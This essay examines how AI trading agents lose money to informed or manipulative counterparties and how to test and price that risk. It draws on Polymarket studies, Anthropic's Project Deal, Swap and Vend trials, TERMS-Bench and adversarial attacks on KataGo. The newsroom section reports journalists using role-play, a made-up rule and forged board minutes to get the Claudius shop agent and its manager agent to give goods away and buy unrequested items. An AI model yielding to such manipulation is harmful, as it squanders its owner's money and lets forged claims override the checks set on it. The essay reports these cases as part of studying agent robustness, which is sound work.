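According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), the United States charged an army master sergeant in April 2026 with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 in 13 Polymarket trades.

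Despite such cases, posting prices on Polymarket has been profitable for many traders. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million trades worth $67 billion in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*. Successful traders tended to post offers, while unsuccessful ones tended to accept other traders' offers. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) reports that Akey and colleagues also concluded that insider trading is unlikely to explain the biggest winners' returns.

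That paper examines a contract on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over the next five minutes. In about 24 hours of trading, market makers gained $45,300 after fees and retail traders lost $66,700. Market makers also sharply reduced their offers when a market was about to close and the outcome was still uncertain. A constant-product pool cannot withdraw its offers, which may be one reason some pools lose money where these market makers do not.

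Few accounts seem to be informed. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, in which 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. Many of these traders may just be skilled. The study identified only 1,950 accounts, about 0.1%, as possible users of non-public information. But according to crypto.news, those accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did.

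Suspected insiders are also concentrated in certain markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that 52% of bets on unlikely outcomes in military markets won, far more than should have. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. An agent that used the average share of informed trading to set one spread for every market would charge too much on bitcoin and far too little on a military strike.

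## Field trials of AI agents that buy and sell for people

In small trials, language-model agents have also bought and sold real goods for people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run several of these trials among its own staff and one in a newspaper's newsroom.

### A marketplace with agents on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate, and the answers shaped the agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had earned or spent. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel,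 and could not consult the employees.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Both models are now more than a year old. Participants did not know how the runs differed or which one would count. The run that counted was all-Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to hand over the goods.

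Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could separate the model's effect from the owner's. Each owner's belongings and interview were the same in every run, whichever model did the bargaining.

### What the stronger model gained

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

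| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so the stronger model was worth about an eighth of the price to a buyer or seller. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

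The price estimates compare the same item across runs. Anthropic also reports a simpler comparison, in which Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, probably because the two groups of buyers bought different things. Anthropic acknowledges that even the same-item estimates may be too high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

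The gap came from bargaining skill rather than hidden facts, since an owner's two agents worked from the same interview. A test on random cases could have found it. The trial provides much less evidence about adverse selection, because the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and would hand over the goods in person, so sellers had little reason to hide a defect. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

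### Why the losing side did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run.

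Owners had little to compare a single deal with. The bike's owner could see that someone had agreed to pay $38, but not that another agent would have got $65. The sale was still a gain if $38 was more than the owner's reservation price. Losses were also usually small. Agents in the real run made an average of 5.4 deals each, so a weaker agent that lost about $2.50 a deal would have cost its owner about $14 in total. When people ranked whole runs, they may have cared more about which items they ended up with than about the prices.

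The fairness scale may also hide some of the difference. A weak agent pays too much when it buys and gets too little when it sells. If the two ends of the scale stand for buyer and seller, these mistakes roughly cancel out in the average.

The survey was also too small to show that nobody noticed. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer their Opus run for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The satisfaction estimate is just as imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from slightly higher satisfaction with Haiku to satisfaction about 0.7 points higher with Opus.

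People also answered the survey before they exchanged the goods. Anyone who had bought a lemon would not have known it yet, so the ratings don't measure hidden quality.

### Whether instructions matter

Some participants wanted a friendly agent, and others told theirs to bargain hard. Sellers who wanted hard bargaining got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sellers' prices. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or the prices buyers paid.

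Anthropic notes that this result is somewhat in tension with *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), a study in which people wrote the instructions for buyer and seller agents themselves. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. Outcomes, if anything, varied more than when people negotiated in person. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic looked at a single trait, aggressiveness, and based its agents' instructions on interviews that Claude conducted, which may have evened out differences between owners. Strong instructions can change a result. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a seller told to be unyielding left a GPT-5.4 buyer with almost nothing.

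### Agents that know too little about their owners

One participant in Project Deal came to collect a snowboard his agent had bought and found that it was identical to one he already owned. The agent had guessed his taste correctly but did not know what he owned.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents knew their users' taste in books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and swapped the books on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's.

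The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent would get about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But given a random pair of these books, an agent would still pick the one its owner liked less 39% of the time.

The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their owners. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. An agent with a stronger model can get a better deal on a book, but it can still buy one its owner has already read if no one has told it so.

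This kind of loss can occur even when the other agents know nothing about the reader's taste, which is a private value. A random test, such as the ranking of ten books, can measure this loss. The result should carry over to trading unless other agents learn which books this agent overrates and offer it those.

### A shop that made money from friendly customers

In Anthropic's other trials, the agent ran a small shop with human customers. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs began Project Vend in 2025 with a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, named Claudius for the trial, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison reproduces part of its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

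Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic counts this check among the most useful changes, although it raised prices and lengthened waits. By the end, the shops had few loss-making weeks.

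Claudius also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, and needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Cash. Cash was a poor check on Claudius because both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses.

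Anthropic says it also helped that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Profit therefore improved because of both a better agent and easier customers, and the figures do not separate the two. Anthropic then took the shop to a newspaper to find customers who had not yet tired of bargaining.

### The newsroom

Anthropic's AI agent Claudius ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025, as Joanna Stern reported in the newspaper. It started with $1,000, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed the rules strictly while only a handful of Stern's colleagues could talk to it.

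The newspaper then gave nearly 70 journalists access to Claudius. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

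After a week, Anthropic installed the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while, this version refused price cuts and special requests. The journalist who had invented the Soviet machine then produced a forged company document and the minutes of a fictitious board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. After discussing it, the two agents accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

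These customers won by persuasion and forged evidence, not by knowing more than Claudius about what a PlayStation was worth. Those threats differ from adverse selection over quality. But by trying one approach after another, the customers learned about the agent's errors, and in that sense they became informed counterparties. Because the price was zero, everyone in the building also benefited from one journalist's discovery.

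An average over individual conversations would understate this risk. Suppose each of 70 customers independently has a 1% chance of talking the shop into giving everything away. In a test on random customers, about 99% of conversations would go well, but the chance that at least one of the 70 succeeds is about 50%.

Claudius's defences were weak, partly by design. Anthropic had added no new protection against manipulation in the second phase, and the head of its testing team told The Wall Street Journal that the model had fewer guardrails than the models its customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as its conversation record grew too long for it to handle. The trial therefore can't show how often a well-protected agent would give in to manipulation.

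### A contract for onions

A few customers in Anthropic's own offices posed a problem closer to the dealer's when they tried to buy gold bars from Claudius for less than the market price, to profit from the difference. Anyone can look up the price of gold, so these customers were using public information to exploit a badly set price, much as snipers do on a stock exchange.

A product engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Anthropic reports that Cash found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed 400 pounds at the midpoint, $0.65. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. At a January price of $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe $60.

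There is no sign that the engineer knew anything about onions. But the contract would appeal mainly to people who expected a shortage, so a shop that offered it to everyone at a middling price would tend to lose money. Neither agent raised concerns about the request. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and Cash called the deal off.

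## How to test an agent against informed counterparties

The journalists found Claudius's weaknesses only after the shop had opened. A developer can look for such weaknesses earlier by running the agent against simulated counterparties or training an opponent to beat it. Once the agent is in use, its owner can compare the prices in completed deals with what the goods later turn out to be worth.

### Checking deals against later values

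A markout compares the price of a deal with a later, better estimate of value. If an agent sells a share at 101 and the share is worth 104 a day later, the markout is −3. Suppose an agent bids 99 and asks 101 whenever the market price is 100, and makes five trades.

| Trade | Value a day later | Half-spread | Lost to the price move | Markout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at 101 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
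| Buys at 99 | 101 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sells at 101 | 104 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Buys at 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sells at 101 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The agent earned 1 per trade, measured against the market price at the time of each trade. The value then moved against it by an average of 0.8, so its net profit was 0.2 per trade.

Five trades are far too few for a real test. If values move with a standard deviation of 5 between the deal and the markout, then for 95% confidence the owner needs about 380 trades to estimate the average markout to within 0.5, and about 9,600 to estimate it to within 0.1.

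Owners should also calculate markouts for each counterparty. An average of 0.2 could mean that the agent earns 0.2 per trade from every customer, or that it earns 1 per trade from four customers in five and loses 3 per trade to the rest.

When a good has no market price, testers need another way to estimate its value later. For example, auditors can check a random sample of the invoices that an agent approved, and a mechanic can inspect some of the cars it bought.

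### Splitting the spread

Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, divided the spread on New York Stock Exchange shares into a part that dealers keep and a part that they lose to information. When a customer buys, the market's estimate of the share's value rises by an amount Z and stays there. The customer also pays an amount C on top, which covers the dealer's costs and profit. If Q is +1 when a customer buys and −1 when a customer sells, then

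change in value = public news + Q × Z,

price = value after the trade + Q × C.

The half-spread is therefore C + Z. Prices bounce back and forth by C as customers alternately buy and sell, but the change of Z is permanent. Glosten and Harris used this difference to estimate C and Z from 800 trades in each of 20 stocks, starting in December 1981.

On average, C was 2.42 cents a share, whatever the size of the trade. Z, the part of the half-spread due to information, was 1.33 cents a share for every 1,000 shares in the trade. Information therefore made up about 35% of the half-spread on a trade of 1,000 shares and about 85% on a trade of 10,000. An agent that does well in a test with small orders may lose money on large ones.

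Measuring a spread by buying and immediately selling back understates it, because the purchase raises the price at which the tester then sells. On 10,000 shares, the full spread was about 31 cents, but a tester using this method would have paid only 18.

The data did not show whether a buyer or a seller had started each trade, so Glosten and Harris inferred this from the price changes. Prices were also rounded to eighths of a dollar, and allowing for this cut the estimate of C from 4.44 cents to 2.42 cents but changed the estimate of Z much less. *Estimation of the bid ask spread and its component*, which uses a similar model, discusses other biases in earlier estimates. An agent's owner has an easier task, because the agent's records show who bought and sold.

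To check whether Z, a part of the spread, reflected information, Glosten and Harris compared 250 stocks. Z was smaller for companies with more outside shareholders, who presumably trade more often for reasons other than private information. It was larger where insiders owned more of the company, as the theory predicts, but that result was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Markouts can mislead if the owner takes them at the wrong time. A dealer who has just sold a lot of stock may temporarily raise prices to attract sellers, and an early markout would make this rise look like a loss to better-informed buyers. An early markout can also miss information that takes time to come out, such as whether a house has damp. A late one includes noise from unrelated news. Taking markouts at several intervals helps to separate these effects.

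Markouts also depend on who has traded with the agent so far. A pilot among colleagues can produce excellent markouts because nobody in it is trying to profit from the agent's mistakes.

### Simulating counterparties with secrets

In a simulation, the developer decides what each counterparty knows and how it behaves. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated test of haggling over a single price. It is a Bayesian game, in which each player has private information and must infer the other's from their actions.

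A program plays the counterparty. For each negotiation, it draws a reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The agent sees only the program's prices and messages, while the tester can see everything.

The program follows fixed rules, with some randomness, to decide when to accept an offer, walk away or make a new offer. When it makes a new offer as a seller, it lowers its price by a fraction of the gap between its last price and its limit. If it last asked 100, its limit is 60 and the fraction is a quarter, its next two prices are about 90 and 82.5. The fraction is larger for urgent or conciliatory sellers and smaller for aggressive ones. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them. According to the TERMS-Bench project page, the scores are calculated from the record of each side's actions, so they don't depend on a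 human or AI judge.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models as agents negotiating with a program in three situations. In the first, some prices suited both sides. The second was the same, except that the program was under more time pressure. In the third, no price suited both sides. They combined each situation with six styles of counterparty, which differed in how strongly the program reacted to the agent and how much its messages revealed. Each model played the same 1,800 negotiations. The table shows results for six of the models and one simple rule, in the cases where a good deal was possible.

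| Agent | Deals made | Share of surplus won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| Rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each round | 99.9% | 38.7% |

The deal rate hardly distinguishes the models, apart from GPT-4o-mini. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest rate of all 13 but came twelfth on surplus. The simple rule closed just as many deals but won much less surplus. When no price suited both sides, almost every model correctly avoided a deal.

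The tester also knows the program's hidden traits, which makes it possible to find out why an agent falls short. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy against the program and measured how far each model fell below it. They then gave the models the correct probabilities for the hidden traits. This closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, but telling the model the actual traits more than closed it. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even when it was told the traits. Better information about the other side would therefore help Claude Opus 4.7 but do little for GPT-4o-mini.

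All 13 models won less surplus, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the program's messages revealed its stance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them play badly.

The program's reservation price is a private value, so TERMS-Bench measures bargaining with hidden information but not adverse selection over quality. A developer could add adverse selection by having the program draw the quality of each item, reveal it only to the seller, and make the item's worth to the buyer depend on that quality. The company-purchase problem would be a good first case because its best offer is known to be zero.

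Zhang and colleagues also ran the test with price histories for 831 Amazon products. The 11 models they included ranked in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the same program played the other side, so this doesn't show that real sellers would behave that way. The program also follows fixed rules and doesn't learn an agent's mistakes from one negotiation to the next.

### Training an opponent to beat the agent

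An opponent that learns can search for an agent's mistakes. The agent's exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by playing the best response to it. In games like rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss, researchers measure this gain relative to what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly.

Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who chooses at random, it wins as often as it loses, just as a perfect player would. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, this opponent gains an average of 0.25 per round, which is the agent's exploitability.

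*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* applies this idea to language models in auctions, markets and public-goods games that are simple enough to solve exactly. In larger games, where nobody can calculate the best response, researchers instead train an opponent and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

The best-known example is a test of KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponents played only KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as they improved. They used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

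The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to block this tactic and trained a new opponent, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new opponent won 95.7% of games against the protected version, even when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play far better than any human.

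Both opponents lose to human amateurs. KataGo's results against good players did not show that such weak players could beat it. Human experts have also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs.

### What KataGo's defences achieved

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was the cause of the weakness.

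| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | New attack's win rate at 65,536 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack in training | Never lost to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage of games | 42% |
| Different type of network | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker, with 512 search steps | 78% |

The defences worked well against earlier attacks but failed against new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and a person could easily learn to stop them. In one quite different attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo took 512 search steps per move.

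The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker against the program from the nine rounds. The attacker won 81% of games when the program took 512 search steps, but only 4% when the program took 4,096. They also found it easy to defend against an attack that doesn't change, so showing that a patched agent beats its old opponent proves little. The test needs a new opponent after every fix, just as the invoice checker needs a new test after every update.

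These results are for programs from 2022 to 2024. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released a stronger network based on transformers. Its greater strength is not evidence that it can resist such attacks, since the earlier versions were also superhuman.

Both players in Go see the whole board, so the attackers' advantage came from having learned KataGo's errors, much like suppliers who know which invoices a checker misreads. But the attackers could also run KataGo's network as often as they liked, while a supplier may get only a few tries before someone notices. Testing against a trained opponent can therefore make real counterparties look more dangerous than they are, even though the opponent may not have found the agent's worst weakness.

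In tests of business agents, the opponent's reward should be its own profit. An opponent rewarded for hurting the agent might turn down profitable deals just to deny the agent its share, which few real suppliers would do.

Training an opponent can take a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches for situations in which an agent fails, without having to train an opponent. For an invoice checker, this would mean searching for invoice formats that it misreads.

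### The informed share at which an agent breaks even

To compare agents, a developer can measure each one's average profit from uninformed customers and its average loss to informed ones. If these are G and L, the average result per arriving customer is

(1 − μ)G − μL,

and the agent breaks even when the informed share μ is G/(G + L).

Suppose agent A gains 5 from an uninformed customer and loses 35 to an informed one. Agent B looks up recent prices and turns down doubtful deals, so it gains only 3 from an uninformed customer but loses only 7 to an informed one.

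| Informed share | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −3 | 1 |

A test on random data includes no informed counterparties, and it ranks agent A above agent B. B does better once more than 6.7% of counterparties are informed. A loses money when that share exceeds 12.5%, and B loses money when it exceeds 30%.

Glosten and Milgrom start from the informed share and work out the spread. The break-even share reverses this calculation.

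The results form a straight line only if the agent treats each customer the same way whatever the mix of informed and uninformed customers. An agent that learns from its trades, like the Q-learning market makers in Colliard's experiment, may change its prices when more customers are informed. Its developer has to test it separately at each informed share and let it adapt each time.

### Simulated competition between agents

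In all these tests, the agent deals with whoever the tester sends. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, propose letting simulated users choose between competing agents and return to the ones that serve them well. They measure each agent's market share and how often users return after trying it.

In one demonstration, ten simulated users asked six language models 500 factual questions. A user who got a correct answer became more likely to choose the same model again. A seventh model then joined for a second round of questions.

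Market shares did not closely follow benchmark scores. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost identical scores, 27.7 and 27.6, but DeepSeek got 21% of the questions in the first round and Llama 14.4%. Qwen3 had by far the best score, and it got 57.8% of the questions in the second round when it had been there from the start, but only 36% when it joined late. With just ten users, chance could explain some of these differences.

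An agent's popularity with informed counterparties can be a bad sign because, unlike users who want correct answers, they can gain from its errors. An invoice checker that overpays will keep its suppliers happy, and a dealer who asks too little will win most of the market. A developer who simulates competition between trading agents should therefore report, alongside market share, each agent's markouts, which measure the profit or loss on its trades against a later market price.

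Kim and colleagues present market measures as a supplement to accuracy scores. They also suggest checking a simulation by comparing its ranking of agents with the agents' real market shares, and testing whether agents can raise their scores without serving users better.

### Refusals, weak opponents and unknown shares

A test that counts only losses favours an agent that refuses every deal. Averaging profit and loss over all arriving customers avoids this problem, because a refusal counts as zero. An agent that always refuses therefore scores zero, whatever share of customers is informed.

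In a commercial version of their test, Zhang and colleagues used another measure, the regret rate. This is the percentage of the best possible profit that an agent fails to earn, including profit missed on deals it refused. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of 192 negotiations and lost money on about a third of the deals it made. Its regret rate was 80%, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for the best simple rule. Its average profit margin was similar to that of other weak agents, so the margin alone would not have revealed the problem.

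Simulated opponents may also be weaker than real ones, which would make the measured loss L too low. The developer should therefore check how much the conclusions depend on L. If real informed customers took twice as much as the simulated ones, A would break even at an informed share of 6.7% instead of 12.5%, and B at 17.6% instead of 30%. B would still tolerate more informed customers than A.

The real informed share is usually unknown, but it can be roughly estimated from results in live use. If agent A earns an average of 2 per customer in use, compared with 5 in the random test, the formula implies an informed share of 3/40, or 7.5%. If informed customers actually take twice as much as the formula assumes, the implied share is only 4%. The owner can't tell from the average alone which case is true. But B would have earned more than A in either case, so the owner can choose B without knowing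 the exact share.

The share of informed counterparties can also change after release, as word of an agent's mistakes spreads. Owners can detect this early by tracking markouts for new customers, and can use the same figures to set fees.

### When a random test is enough

An i.i.d. benchmark remains the right test when nobody selects cases for reasons related to the agent's errors, because the covariance term is zero. It also works for some private values, such as an owner's taste in books. During development, it is an easy way to check that a new version has not become worse at ordinary cases. It also provides G, the profit from uninformed customers, which is needed to calculate the break-even share.

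The same agent may need different tests for different jobs. If a company uses its invoice checker to sort last year's archive, suppliers can no longer influence which invoices it processes, so a random sample of the archive is the right test. If the checker approves new payments, suppliers have a reason to learn what mistakes it makes.

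## How to price the expected loss and limit it

An owner can add the cost of informed counterparties to the fee for using an agent, as a dealer adds it to the spread. Suppose the company with the invoice checker lets suppliers pay a fee to have the agent check and pay their invoices the same day, while the others wait a month for a clerk. Each mistake by the agent costs the company $1,000, and running costs are negligible.

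The agent misreads 2% of random invoices, so the company would break even on them with a fee of $20 per invoice. But if 5% of suppliers are informed and send only invoices that the agent misreads, the error rate rises to 6.9% and the break-even fee rises to $69.

Honest suppliers pay most of the cost of informed ones. An honest supplier costs the company an average of $20 per invoice but pays $69, which is $49 too much. An informed supplier costs $1,000 per invoice and pays the same $69. Out of every 100 invoices, the 95 from honest suppliers bring in $4,655 more than they cost. This surplus covers the shortfall on the five from informed suppliers, so the company breaks even.

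Informed suppliers account for $50 of the $69 fee. Halving their share to 2.5% would cut the fee to $44.50. Halving the agent's error rate on ordinary invoices would cut it only to $59.50 if informed suppliers could still find invoices that the agent misreads.

### When the fee drives honest users away

Suppose half the honest suppliers decide that same-day payment isn't worth $69 and leave. The informed suppliers stay, because they still gain $931 per invoice. Their share rises from 5% to about 9.5%, and the error rate becomes

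0.905 × 2% + 0.095 × 100% = 11.3%.

The break-even fee is now about $113. If same-day payment is worth $150 to each of the remaining honest suppliers, they stay and the fee stops rising. If it is worth only $100, they leave too, and the fee would have to rise to $1,000. At that fee even informed suppliers gain nothing, so the service closes, much as Glosten and Milgrom's market does when too many traders are informed.

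Customers usually leave more gradually. In the table, the service is worth between $0 and a maximum of either $300 or $200 to each honest supplier, with every value equally likely. The informed share is 5% when the service is free, and the owner recalculates the fee after each group of suppliers leaves.

| Round | Fee if the maximum is $300 | Fee if the maximum is $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $69 | $69 |
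| 2 | $83 | $93 |
| 3 | $86 | $108 |
| 4 | $87 | $120 |
| 5 | $88 | $134 |
| 6 | $88 | $155 |
| 7 | $88 | $207 |

If the most any honest supplier would pay is $300, the fee settles at $88 and 71% of honest suppliers stay. If the most is $200, the seventh fee is more than any of them would pay. The service can break even only if this maximum is at least about $223. Below that, no fee covers the losses, so the owner has to reduce them.

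### Limits, delays and refusals

A size limit reduces what an informed counterparty can take. If the company offers same-day payment only on invoices where a mistake costs at most $300, even a 6.9% error rate costs no more than $20.70 per invoice on average, close to the fee from the random test. But suppliers with bigger invoices lose the service. An informed supplier can also split a large bill into small ones, so the limit should apply to each supplier's total over a month or a quarter.

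Insurers can also use limits to sort customers. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, in *The IO of selection markets*, describe a classic model in which low-risk customers get only partial cover. High-risk customers want more cover, so they choose a different policy, which reveals their risk. This would not work well for the invoice service. If only informed suppliers chose the high limit, the fee for it would have to equal the whole loss, so they would choose the low limit instead.

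Delay gives the owner time to notice warning signs. For example, a company that holds each payment for three days may notice that a supplier has suddenly switched to an unusual format. But honest suppliers are paying for speed, and some will leave if they have to wait.

The owner can also refuse some business instead of charging more for it. Einav and colleagues describe a similar choice in lending. A higher interest rate attracts borrowers with riskier projects, who keep the gains if the project succeeds and default if it fails, so lenders may do better to turn some applicants away. The owner gives up little business by refusing if it knows where the agent goes wrong. If all the invoice checker's errors come from one format that makes up 2% of ordinary invoices, the company can send that format to the clerk, but it can't do this for a fault that only its suppliers have found.

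### Screening counterparties

Suppose the company checks suppliers' trading histories before admitting them to the service. The check keeps out 80% of the informed suppliers but also 10% of the honest ones. The informed share among those admitted falls from 5% to 1.2%, and the break-even fee falls from $69 to about $31. But 70% of the suppliers turned away are honest, because far more honest suppliers applied.

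Screening by reputation also works less well when a counterparty can easily start again under another name. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, notes that the penalty for bad conduct can't exceed the cost of a new identity. If a supplier can open a new account for $50, the threat of exclusion won't deter it from taking $1,000.

### When inspection and proof help

Xie's main subject is what agents can usefully prove to each other. In Xie's model, a seller's pricing agent and a buyer's buying agent each estimate what an item is worth to the buyer. Their owners set the rules in advance. The seller's rule leaves the buyer a share η of the value, as the pricing agent estimates it. The buyer's rule demands a share σ of the value, as the buying agent estimates it. If the two estimates are m_S and m_B, the agents can trade only when

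(1 − η)m_S ≤ (1 − σ)m_B.

Suppose both rules set the buyer's share at 20%. The pricing agent values the item at $100 and asks $80. The buying agent values it at $90 and will pay at most $72. They make no deal, although their owners chose the same split.

The seller could prove that its agent followed the rule, which Xie calls execution attestation. This helps when the buyer suspects that the seller's agent is charging more than its rule allows, but it wouldn't help here, because the agents disagree about the value. Signal attestation, which is proof of the information behind the seller's estimate, might persuade the buying agent to raise its own estimate, though neither kind of attestation proves what the item is worth.

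The same reasoning shows when a buyer should pay for an inspection. In one of Xie's numerical examples, scaled up to dollars, an item is equally likely to be worth $100 or $300, and the buyer demands a 20% share of the expected value. The seller's information is right 78% of the time and the buyer's 72%. If the buyer's information is favourable, the buyer should pay up to $224 when the seller's is also favourable, but only $147 when it is not.

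- At $140 the buyer should accept whatever the seller knows, and at $230 it should refuse, so learning the seller's information is worth nothing.
- At $200 the buyer should refuse without an inspection, because its limit is then $195. An inspection has a 62% chance of finding that the seller's information is favourable, in which case the buyer gains $24 on top of its required share. The inspection is therefore worth about $15.

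This assumes that the buyer learns nothing from the price. If the seller asked $200 only when its information was favourable, the buyer could accept without inspecting.

Proof may also lead buyers to set looser rules. In another of Xie's examples, the buyer demands a 25% share when it has no proof of how the seller's agent sets prices, and the seller lets its agent charge whatever earns the most. With execution attestation, the seller restrains its agent and the buyer accepts a 5% share. But if the example's other numbers stay the same, proof has this effect only when the stricter rule costs the buyer between 0.220 and 0.228, where the item is worth 1 or 3. Xie's paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this would happen.

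Sellers may also offer too little proof, because they pay for it while the savings on inspections go to buyers. They may offer too much if the proof mainly justifies higher prices.

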